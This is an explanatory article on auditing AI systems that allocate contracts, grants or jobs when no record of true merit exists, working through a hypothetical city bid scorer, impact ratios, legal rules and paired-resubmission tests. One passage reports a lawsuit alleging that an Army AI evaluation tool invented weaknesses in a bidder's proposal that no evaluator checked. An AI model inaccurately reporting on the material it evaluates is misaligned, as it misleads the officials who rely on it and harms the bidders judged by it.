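# Auditing an AI allocation system's fairness when no ground truth of merit exists

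## Why allocation decisions often have no correct answers to check against

An allocation system decides which applicants get something scarce, such as a contract, a grant or a job interview. Committees with scoring sheets have long done this work, and machine-learning models now do part of it. These models need auditing, which means checking whether they treat applicants fairly. An auditor usually cannot count mistakes in contract awards the way they could count a spam filter's mistakes by reading a sample of messages. That would require a ground truth of merit. Merit here means whatever should decide the allocation under the published criteria, and ground truth is an independent record of the correct decision in each case. For most contracts, grants and interviews, nobody has such a record or can compile one afterwards.

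*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), a paper in sociological theory, describes the basic problem. An institution has a fixed number of units of some good and more candidates than units. It ranks the candidates on a criterion and allocates units from the top of the ranking until they run out. Often it cannot observe the criterion when it has to decide, because the criterion lies in the future or measuring it for everyone would cost too much. It then predicts the criterion from what it can observe. For example, a bank may use applicants' repayment of past loans to predict whether they will repay the next one.

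### Where such systems are in use

Employers make heavy use of AI allocation systems. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes products that score job applicants from one-way video interviews, or from games that time how long a player waits before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that these products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance.

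US government agencies have begun bringing AI into bid evaluation. US Special Operations Command told bidders in one solicitation that it might use AI to summarize proposals, check compliance and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks, but that officials would make every final judgment (law firm Burr & Forman, *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*). The Army expected to fund two AI tools for choosing among bidders in fiscal 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Army Expands AI-Enabled Acquisition Effort With Source Selection Tools, ARP Prototypes*). In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, the bid-protest lawyer Timm (2026) counted more than 50 published AI uses at civilian agencies that touch procurement or administrative work. A program that checks page counts applies a fixed rule that anyone can inspect, but a generative model that drafts a proposal's "weaknesses" contributes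 to the judgment itself.

As of late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI in bid evaluations, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). More general rules still apply. As Timm points out, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing code, requires human evaluators to exercise independent judgment and document it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB), classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test a high-impact tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a human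 review and a chance to appeal.

The memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact omits bid evaluation, but the list is expressly incomplete. An agency whose staff sign every rating can argue that the model's output was never a principal basis for the award, so the wording leaves more room than Timm allows when he says bid evaluation clearly qualifies. Agencies have used that room, and only one of the 50-odd civilian uses that Timm counted was labeled high-impact. OMB also includes military departments in the memo's general scope, although Timm treats the Defense Department as entirely exempt. The memo's stated exemptions for Defense concern publishing an AI strategy and listing individual uses. A newer policy from the General Services Administration, a central federal purchasing agency, covers AI in the contracts that the government signs but leaves open how officials may score the bids.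 Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported its release on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking.

### A city agency with 2,000 bids

In a hypothetical case, a city agency awards 400 contracts a year, with five bids for each. A language model scores the 2,000 bids against the published criteria. Newcomers to city work submit 800 bids and win 120 contracts, while incumbents submit 1,200 and win 280. The selection rate, the share of a group's bids that win, is 15% for newcomers and 23.3% for incumbents. A newcomers' trade association complains, and the agency hires an auditor.

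The auditor would first want a list of the 400 bids that should have won. No such list exists, for three separate reasons.

### Three ways the correct answer goes missing

People disagree about what merit is. The city's criteria may include price, technical quality and experience, but how much experience should outweigh a 5% lower price is a choice that no measurement can settle. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* distinguishes four principles for allocating a good: equality, desert, need and efficiency. Applied to the same five bids, they could produce different winners. One official wants the cheapest competent firm, another thinks a long record of good work deserves a reward, and a third would rather keep a struggling local business alive. Published criteria reduce this disagreement but don't end it. Evaluators of technical proposals still have to judge risk, feasibility and the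 credibility of a management plan, which George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) describes as matters of context and experience that no mechanical procedure can settle. Even expert reviewers often score the same grant proposal differently.

Evaluators usually pick something measurable as a stand-in for merit. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives an example from hiring, using a framework that Jacobs and Wallach proposed in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). "Employee quality" is a construct, something that nobody observes directly. Suppose an employer measures it by each candidate's average salary over the past three years. That average is exact, but using it makes existing pay gaps between men and women, or between racial groups, part of the definition of quality. An auditor who checked the hiring tool against average salary would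 find the tool accurate despite those gaps.

The second gap is missing outcomes. Even if everyone in the city agreed that merit meant finishing the job on time and on budget, the agency would learn this only about the 400 bids that won. Statisticians call such data selective labels because the label, meaning the outcome that would show whether a decision was right, appears only for accepted cases. Suppose that all 400 contracts went perfectly. The share of newcomers' bids that would have led to a good contract could then be anywhere from 15%, if every losing newcomer would have failed, to 100%, if none would have. For incumbents, the range is 23.3% to 100%. The agency can't narrow either range from its files without a further assumption about the losers.

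Worse, a system that learns only from its own selections can reinforce its mistakes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme example. Every applicant is qualified, but 90% have one value of some feature and 10% have the other. A model that starts out giving the feature any weight in favor of the 10% accepts only them. They all succeed, and retraining on those successes makes the model put as much weight on the feature as its settings allow, whereas a model trained on everyone's outcomes would give it none. The recorded successes are accurate but contain no information about the applicants the model rejected.

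The award also changes the outcome. A laboratory that wins a grant hires staff, buys equipment and publishes papers, and it could have done little of this without the money. Its success partly results from the decision that the auditor wants to check. Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the thing predicted, as when a forecast of serious illness prompts early treatment and the patient stays well. In the city's case, the effect carries over into later years. A newcomer that wins becomes an incumbent with a track record to cite in its next bid, while an equally able firm that lost has no such record. Valdrighi and colleagues tested their methods on simulated lending, so their experiments don't estimate the size of this effect for contracts or grants.

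### Why error rates cannot settle the matter

The best-known findings in algorithmic fairness compare error rates between groups. The standard example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. As Narayanan recounts, ProPublica's reporters found that the false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice that for white defendants. A false positive was a defendant the tool flagged as high risk who did not reoffend. The reporters could calculate these rates because they could look up what the defendants later did.

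Two common measures show where the dependence arises. Here, *A* = 1 if an applicant wins, *Y* = 1 if the applicant deserved to win, and *Z* is the applicant's group.

- Equality of opportunity compares P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *Z*), the success rate of deserving applicants in each group.
- Accuracy parity compares P(*A* = *Y* | *Z*), the share of correct decisions in each group.

Both contain *Y*, and for 1,600 of the city's 2,000 bids *Y* is blank. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows why an auditor can't solve this by computing the measures on the winners alone. Everyone in that sample won, so the success rate of the deserving is 100% in every group. The gap in equality of opportunity is therefore always zero, however badly the system treated the people it rejected, and an audit report could present that zero as evidence of fairness.

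A subtler repair is to train a second model to guess the missing outcomes. The same paper works out what this does to the simplest comparison, the gap between groups in the share of applicants who are qualified:

observed gap = true gap + (*r*₁*ε*₁ − *r*₀*ε*₀)

Here *r* is a group's rejection rate and *ε* is the average error of the guesses about that group's rejected members. The city rejects 85% of newcomers' bids and 76.7% of incumbents'. If the second model overrates rejected newcomers by ten percentage points and is right on average about rejected incumbents, the observed gap moves by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 points, which is slightly more than the 8.3-point difference in selection rates that started the complaint.

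Nobody can observe *ε* directly, since it concerns bids that never became contracts. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it by reweighting the records of applicants whom earlier versions of the system accepted. In partly simulated tests, their method performed almost as well as one with access to all the true outcomes. The method requires that the system at some point accepted applicants like those it now rejects. It also assumes that a decision does not immediately change the outcome it is judged by, which a contract award plainly can do.

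### Past decisions as a stand-in

The city can easily compare the model's decisions with the awards that human panels made before the model arrived, but the reassuring percentage this produces measures only how closely the model imitates the panels. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* names three faults to expect in historical data: missing or misrepresented groups, mislabeled outcomes, and a record of past discrimination. Newcomers are exposed to all three because firms that haven't worked for the city appear little in its files. If the old panels favored familiar names, a model that copied this preference would look more accurate than one that didn't. Amazon had the same general problem with a résumé screener, which it scrapped after finding that the tool had a gender bias. Narayanan counts this as one of the few cases that have been more or less remedied.

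### What the 15% and the 23.3% can show

An auditor can calculate selection rates without ground truth, unlike error rates, and the city's gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the agency drew each winner at random from the five bids, newcomers could expect 160 contracts a year, give or take about ten, and would almost never get as few as the 120 they won.

The same gap in selection rates could come from a model that always picks the best bid or from one that wrongly rejects many newcomers. Suppose that exactly one bid for each contract deserved to win. In one scenario, newcomers submitted the best bid for 120 contracts, and the model chose correctly all 400 times. In another, newcomers submitted the best bid for 200 contracts, and at least 80 of those bids, or 40%, lost. The agency's records would be identical in both scenarios. Incumbents may write better bids because they know the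 city's buildings and paperwork, the model may be reacting to company names it has encountered before, or both may be true. Equal selection rates wouldn't show that the model chose correctly either. If newcomers had won 160 contracts and incumbents 240, each group would have had a selection rate of 20%, but in the first scenario at least 40 of the newcomers' wins would have come at the expense of a better bid. Anti-discrimination rules in employment treat a gap in selection rates as a reason to investigate further, and auditors can sensibly treat this gap the same way.

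### Four claims that remain testable

An auditor who gives up on asking whether the right bids won can still test four narrower claims.

The system is consistent. If the agency submits the same bid twice and the model accepts it once and rejects it once, at least one of those decisions was not based on merit, however merit is defined.

An auditor can test whether a system ignores irrelevant details without knowing who deserved the job. Journalists tested Retorio, a product that scores applicants from video, by digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate. According to Narayanan, the score for the same video rose sharply, though the bookshelf should have had no effect.

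The claim that the system sets the same bar for each group is the hardest of the four to test well. The evidence comes partly from how the winners perform, but the award itself can affect their performance, and outcomes for the losers are missing.

Passing these tests is less informative than failing any one of them, because a bad scorer can still pass. A scorer that ranked road repair bids by page count would give the same bid the same score every time and ignore the bidder's name, but page count is a poor way to choose a bid.

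The last claim is that people can get the system's errors corrected, and a current lawsuit shows how that can be tested. Trax International lost an Army contract worth roughly $450 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range. It alleges that an AI tool invented references to its proposal and that no evaluator checked them, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The Army has conceded that its records do not support one of the weaknesses it assigned to Trax. Trax argues that removing that weakness could have changed the result, since the winner's price was $29.4 million higher. The court does not need to know which company would have done the work better to decide whether anyone checked the evaluation and whether the Army must redo it.

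## Setting the audit's question before seeing the results

An auditor who chooses the comparison after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict on the city's bid scorer. The audit plan should therefore settle beforehand which bids are comparable, which differences between groups a fair system may show, which cues should have no effect, and how large a gap has to be before it matters. A cue is a detail, such as a company's name, that signals which group a bidder belongs to. Even the simplest test, a comparison of selection rates, involves these choices, though auditors often make them without saying so.

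### The impact ratio

An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Newcomers win with 15% of their bids and incumbents with 23.3%, so the newcomers' impact ratio is 15 ÷ 23.3, or 0.64.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule as the benchmark that US auditors usually apply. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence that a hiring practice has an adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". The rule doesn't bind the city, because it concerns employment and newcomers are not a race, sex or ethnic group, but the city can use it as a scale. The city would reach 0.8 if newcomers won 140 of the 400 contracts, 20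 more than they do now.

The ratio doesn't show how many decisions it is based on. An agency that accepted 3 of 20 newcomers' bids and 7 of 30 incumbents' would also have a ratio of 0.64, but awarding just one of those contracts to a newcomer instead of an incumbent would bring it to 1. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor compares acceptances or rejections. The city rejected 76.7% of incumbents' bids and 85% of newcomers', which gives a ratio of 0.90, much closer to 1.

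### Local Law 144 and other legal duties

New York City's Local Law 144 centers on the impact ratio and applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, and enforcement began on July 5, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

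The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.64 has still met the audit requirement.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss disparities in who is selected. If half the newcomers' bids and half the incumbents' bids scored above the median, the city's scorer would have a perfect ratio of 1, but newcomers could still win only 120 contracts, because only the highest of five scores wins.

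Missing data can also change the ratio a lot. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.8. Adding 20 rejected applicants who didn't state their sex would lower it to 0.67 if all 20 were women, or raise it to 0.96 if all were men. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants with no demographic data, they found that many audited tools could fall below four-fifths.

They also had trouble finding audits. By early November 2024 they had located 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The small number of audits doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law. A tool falls under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses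 it to overrule human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether any of these applies. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) is named for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 386 impact ratios collected for that paper, 96% were above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't cover them.

Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, summarized in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The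 department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The past record may poorly predict the next few years. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has a bigger budget, more staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to take stock of their automated hiring tools.

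Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including some credit-scoring systems, to look for bias and reduce it through how they handle data. South Africa restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated profiling. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the New York, EU and South African rules offer little help in judging the evidence from an audit. The city's auditor gets even less guidance, because the New York and Illinois rules cover jobs, not contracts.

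### Adjusting for an incumbent's track record

The agency will probably object that the 0.64 figure comes from comparing unlike bidders, since incumbents have more experience. The auditor's natural reply is to make an adjusted comparison, using only bids that are alike in some respect. Auditors usually do this with a regression, but a table shows the logic. Suppose a "strong" record means at least five completed public contracts, for this city or any other client.

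| Track record | Newcomers' bids | Newcomers' wins | Incumbents' bids | Incumbents' wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Thin | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |

The totals are still 120 wins for newcomers and 280 for incumbents. Within each row, however, the two groups win equally often, so the adjusted impact ratio is 1. The whole gap arises because fewer newcomers have a strong record.

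If a strong record predicts good work, the adjusted figure is the better one, and an auditor who reported only 0.64 would have made an error called omitted-variable bias, which means leaving out a legitimate factor that differs between the groups. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, consider it "the rule rather than the exception". For instance, loan officers may look at an applicant's payment history, which the auditor's data may not include. If payment history differs by race, the auditor may find discrimination where there was none.

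The opposite error, called included-variable bias, is to control for a factor that itself carries the discrimination. Jung and colleagues take their main example from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. Duke Power had required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. An auditor who compared only employees with the same schooling would have found a smaller racial gap, or none, because the comparison removes the effect of the disputed rule. Similarly, an auditor who compared only mortgage applicants from the same neighborhood would miss redlining, the refusal of mortgages in minority neighborhoods.

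The city's table is consistent with either explanation. If firms with thin records do equally good work, the preference for strong records resembles the diploma rule, and the adjusted ratio of 1 hides the problem. A firm's record also depends partly on earlier awards. If the old panels favored familiar firms, an auditor who controls for track record treats the results of that favoritism as merit. The comparison also depends on how the agency defines a track record. If it had counted only contracts with this city, no newcomer would have a strong record, and the top row would contain no newcomers to compare with the incumbents.

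Jung and colleagues propose a method meant to avoid both errors. The auditor first uses all the available information to estimate how likely each person is to have a good or bad outcome, then compares decisions between groups while controlling only for that estimate. A factor such as schooling therefore counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. Finally, the auditor checks how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result.

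They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The gap was substantially larger than the estimate from an ordinary regression that controlled for everything in the data, so the ordinary method missed much of the disparity.

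The city can't copy the method directly because the method needs a measurable outcome. The police data recorded whether a search turned up a weapon. The agency has outcomes only for its 400 winners, and winning the contract affected those outcomes.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres had earlier suggested keeping the doubtful factor in the comparison but capping its weight at a level someone can justify. This remedy is cruder, but it needs no outcome data. Jung and colleagues object that such caps are hard to set and defend. They are easier to set and defend in procurement, because agencies often publish their weights. If the city's criteria give experience 10 points out of 100, and the gap disappears only when experience counts for 30, the extra 20 points need an explanation.

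An audit could reasonably account for track record or leave it out, so the auditor should report both results, 0.64 and 1. The plan should still name one of the two calculations as the main test and give the reason, before anyone has done either.

### Describing a fair system in advance

Whether a gap is evidence of unfairness depends on what we assume a fair system would produce. Newcomers' 120 wins are far too few if a fair system would give every bid an equal chance, but they are exactly the number to expect if a fair system may reward strong records as heavily as in the table above.

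Jafta and colleagues call such a description a "fair world", and they have designed an audit procedure that requires someone to declare it first. Their subject is decisions about people in places, such as loans and insurance. Bad outcomes often cluster in certain districts, sometimes for acceptable reasons, such as a local flood risk, and sometimes because the district's residents belong to a disadvantaged group. The procedure has six steps:

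1. Declare which qualifications make two people comparable, and justify each one.
2. Declare the fair world, including how much the outcomes may vary from place to place.
3. Estimate where the protected group lives and how location affects people's recorded qualifications, without using the decisions under audit.
4. Calculate the disparity between comparable people, along with its uncertainty.
5. Compare that disparity with what the declared fair world would produce in the same population.
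6. Report the verdict together with the declarations it depends on.

The first two steps are value judgments that a regulator declares. The regulator should consult experts and affected people about who is comparable. The auditor carries out the computations in steps 3 to 5. The last step is the report to the regulator.

For step 4, Jafta and colleagues use a measure that compares pairs of people with similar qualifications:

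*T* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ |*π*ᵢ − *π*ⱼ| *Δ*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *w* is larger when two people's qualifications are more alike, and *π* is the estimated probability that a resident of a person's location belongs to the protected group. *Δ* equals 1 if the person whose location has the higher *π* got the bad decision while the other got the good one, and 0 otherwise. The measure ranges from 0 to 1.

Even a fair system scores above zero on this measure. If two equally good applicants each have an independent 20% chance of success, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the one from the more heavily protected area loses and the other wins. A fair system's expected score depends on who lives where and which applicants are comparable, so it differs between cities.

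Step 5 deals with this by simulation. The auditor fits the declared fair world to the city's own data, generates 499 alternative sets of decisions from it, and calculates the disparity for each. The city fails if its actual disparity falls in roughly the top 5% of the results.

Nobody knows whether a real system is fair, so Jafta and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial cities, each with 800 residents. They made the decisions fair in some cities and unfair in others, and let outcomes cluster by area for harmless reasons in both kinds of city. A sound audit should wrongly flag about 5% of the fair cities.

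| How the auditor set the benchmark | Inputs on residence and merit | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions depend on merit alone | Known exactly | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Threshold borrowed from other cities | Known exactly | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Calibrated on the city itself | Known exactly | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Threshold borrowed from other cities | Estimated | 9.2% | 27.4% |
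| Calibrated on the city itself | Estimated | 3.4% | 22.4% |

A harmless cluster of bad outcomes may happen to overlap with the area where a city's protected group lives. An auditor whose model of a fair city excludes such clusters will mistake the overlap for discrimination, which happened in 15.9% of the fair cities. The threshold borrowed from simulated cities without clusters wrongly flagged as many as 21.0%. Calibrating each audit on its own city reduced false alarms to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but it also reduced detection. In the realistic version, where the auditor has to estimate the inputs, the share of unfair cities caught fell from 27.4% to 22.4%.

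Two of the simulated cities show how a borrowed threshold can fail a fair system and pass an unfair one. The threshold was 0.0441. City A was fair but scored 0.0468, so a regulator relying on that single published number would have failed it, although a fair system there could easily score up to 0.0508. City B was unfair but scored 0.0405, so it would have passed, although a fair system there would rarely score above 0.0396. Calibrating the threshold to each city gave the right answer for both.

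Collecting more data does not fix a bad declaration. With 400 residents, the merit-only benchmark wrongly flagged 11.0% of fair cities, and with 1,600 it flagged 21.4%. A larger sample makes the mismatch between the false assumption and the data easier to detect, and the auditor mistakes that mismatch for unfairness.

Whoever writes the declaration in step 2 also has a great deal of power over the verdict. In one set of tests with known inputs, the setting that Jafta and colleagues chose caught 46.6% of unfair cities, while a setting that accepted much finer geographic patterns as legitimate caught only 14.6%. An organization that could choose the setting after seeing the results could often get the verdict it wanted. Jafta and colleagues therefore recommend a time-stamped audit plan, like a clinical trial registration, and want auditors to also report the verdict under slightly stricter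 and looser settings.

These results come from simulations, and the realistic version covers only one size of city and one strength of unfairness. In that version, the audit caught about one unfair city in five, so passing such an audit is weak evidence of fairness, as Jafta and colleagues stress.

Their warning about thresholds concerns geographic data, but the four-fifths rule has a similar weakness. If the city drew its 400 winners at random, newcomers' impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in about one year in fifty. If an agency a tenth of the size, with 40 contracts and the same mix of bidders, also drew at random, the ratio would fall below 0.8 in about one year in five.

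### Listing the cues and choosing a meaningful gap

Whether a detail is relevant depends on what is being allocated. Jafta and colleagues give location as an example. An insurer can reasonably charge more for flood cover in a wet valley than in a desert, but a lender shouldn't mark someone down for living in a poor neighborhood. In the city's case, a firm's address might matter for emergency road repairs, where crews have to arrive quickly, but not for payroll software.

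The city also needs to decide whether company names should count. An incumbent's name may appear many times in a language model's training data. If the city wants reputation to count only through the references in the bid, the name is a cue, and the auditor can later test its effect by resubmitting a bid with only the name changed. The newcomers' association should see the list and comment on it before the tests begin. Otherwise the agency can respond to any unfavorable result by saying that the detail was relevant after all.

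The plan should also state how large a gap would justify action, preferably as a number of contracts. Suppose the agency and the association agree that a shortfall of 20 contracts a year would be serious. The auditor must then check whether the data could reveal it. Chance alone moves the newcomers' total by about ten contracts in a typical year. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a test on one year of awards would detect a true shortfall of 20 only about half the time, while a test on three years would detect it about 95% of the time. Finding nothing significant in one year is therefore weak evidence against a gap of that size, and the report should give these detection rates beside the result.

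### Which records the auditor sees

An organization can pass an audit by choosing which genuine records to disclose. Suppose the agency gives the auditor 500 of its 2,000 bids: 200 from newcomers, of which 40 won, and 300 from incumbents, of which 60 won. Both groups have a selection rate of 20%, so the impact ratio is 1. The sample also looks representative, because its share of newcomer bids (40%) and its overall selection rate (20%) match the full file. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is general, and that a hand-picked sample can look both fair and representative when the full data are neither balanced nor fair.

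They consider a large sample the most effective safeguard in practice, because it leaves less room for undetected manipulation. They also advise auditors not to let the organization choose the sample freely, to make sure they can see the full data or request more where possible, and to use several tests of whether the sample matches the full data. In the example above, comparing the newcomers' selection rate in the sample (20%) with their rate in the full file (15%) would have shown at once that the sample was chosen selectively.

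The city's auditor does not need a sample to calculate selection rates. A list of 2,000 bids with the bidder, score and result for each is a small file, and the auditor can check the winners against published award notices. Sampling makes sense only for slower work, such as reading the bids.

Even a complete file can mislead if it starts too late in the process. Suppose clerks had thrown out 200 of the newcomers' 800 bids over missing forms before the model scored anything, and the agency's file listed only scored bids. Newcomers would appear to have won 120 of 600, or 20%, and their impact ratio would rise from 0.64 to 0.86, even though nobody had falsified a record. The plan should therefore start from every bid received and count the bids that drop out at each stage.

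### When the model changes

A thorough audit can take several months, and the organization may replace or retrain its model in the meantime, which may change the gap the auditor measured. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study what an auditor can still certify in that case. An earlier proposal required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the audit's test cases, but this blocks nearly every useful improvement.

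Ajarra and Basu have the owner tell the auditor which family of models any update will come from. The auditor then looks for models in that family with the same difference in selection rates as the audited one. In the weaker form of the audit, finding one such model is enough. In the stronger form, the auditor has to identify all of them, and the owner may switch to any of them without changing the audited result. Ajarra and Basu prove that both forms are possible for any finite family of models.

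This guarantee is narrow. A new bid scorer with the same 8.3-point gap between newcomers and incumbents could pick entirely different newcomers, or score bids differently based on company names when the old one did not. The guarantee also depends on the owner knowing what the next model will be, and an agency that rents a language model from a vendor may learn of an update only after it happens.

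The agency can protect itself more simply by recording the model version, its instructions and the scoring weights for every contract. After any change, it can have the new version score last year's 2,000 bids and compare the selection rates with the old ones. If the rates differ, the earlier finding no longer describes the system in use. Even if they match, the auditor still has to repeat any test of individual cues.

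Updates also limit how much data an auditor can use. With three years of awards all decided by the same system, an auditor would detect a 20-contract shortfall about 95% of the time. But if the vendor replaced the model each January, the auditor would have to audit each year separately, and each audit would have about an even chance of missing the shortfall.

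## Resubmitting applications with one detail changed

One year of awards gives the city's auditor 400 decisions to study, and the vendor may have replaced the model before the next 400 arrive. The auditor can get more decisions without waiting, because the model can score any number of bids. The auditor can take an old bid, change one detail that should have no effect, and resubmit it to see whether the decision changes. The original and the altered bid are paired applications, which are identical except for one cue. If they receive different decisions, they are a discordant pair.

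The test has three stages:

1. Submit the same bids again without changing anything. This measures repeatability, which is how often the system gives the same decision when the same application comes in again.
2. Change something unrelated to merit or group, such as a hobby on a résumé or an applicant's place in a list.
3. Change the cue that signals the group, such as the firm's name.

The first two stages supply the baseline for the third. Some decisions change even when the bid is unchanged, and more may change after any edit. An auditor who skips to the third stage can therefore find discordant pairs in an impartial system.

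The auditor needs a copy of the scorer with the agency's model version, instructions and settings. In each trial, the auditor puts one bid back among the four rivals it originally faced, keeps the rivals' scores unchanged, and records the bid's new score and whether it would now win.

### Correspondence audits of employers

The third stage uses a method much older than language models, called a correspondence audit. Researchers in Britain were sending employers matched fictitious applications by about 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used the method in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sending nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers.

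For their 2004 study of hiring discrimination, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people misjudged. They answered most job ads with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one of each pair and a White-sounding name to the other. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black-sounding names about 15. A White-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for applicants with White-sounding names and by less for those with Black-sounding names.

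Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews, but no two people differ only in race, and the actors knew the study's purpose. Randomly assigning names to applications avoids both problems and also works without a ground truth of merit.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes an experiment that sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance that an employer made contact by 2.1 percentage points. This gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gender gap was not significant, but its standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points, because some favored men and others favored women. Some applications mentioned academic or political clubs, and J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United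 States* reports no significant differences in contact rates by club membership.

An average near zero can therefore hide employers that are biased in opposite directions. The same may be true of AI systems, so published averages can't show that the city's scorer is fair. The city's auditor has an advantage over these researchers, because a model can judge the same bid afresh any number of times, while a recruiter might well notice a repeated résumé.

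### Submitting the same bid twice

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, and at higher values it sometimes chooses another.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's decisions change when the input stays the same. A medical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps, processed each of 16 invented patient cases ten times. Across six yes-or-no decisions, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor explained which models were less consistent,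 so an agency has to measure the rate for its own scorer.

Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way all ten times. The disagreement was concentrated in borderline cases, which in bidding would be contracts where two bids score almost the same.

In a pilot by the same researchers, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Resubmitting the original description changed 5 of 24. Without that rerun, an auditor could easily have attributed all six changes to the new description. The comparison was also flawed because the researchers had reworded one of the prompts partway through, which affected two of the six decisions.

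It is tempting to conclude that a name swap is harmless if it changes no more decisions than a plain rerun, but Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. Suppose a bid wins with probability *p*₁ under an incumbent's name and *p*₀ under a newcomer's. The flip rate is the share of pairs that are discordant, and its expected value is:

expected flip rate = ½(*f*₁ + *f*₀) + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

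Here *f* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) is how often two submissions under the same name get different decisions. If *p*₁ is 0.5 and *p*₀ is 0.4, reruns get different decisions 50% of the time under the first name and 48% under the second, an average of 49%. Swapping the names gives a flip rate of 50%. A newcomer's name lowers this bid's chance of success by ten percentage points, yet the flip rate rises by only one. The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so a small but consistent disadvantage barely affects it, and the auditor has to check which way the changes go.

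Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't always remove it. In the same study, three of four models running on a local computer gave identical answers every time at that setting, but a model accessed over the internet still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers removed only 39% of the inconsistency in the main model.

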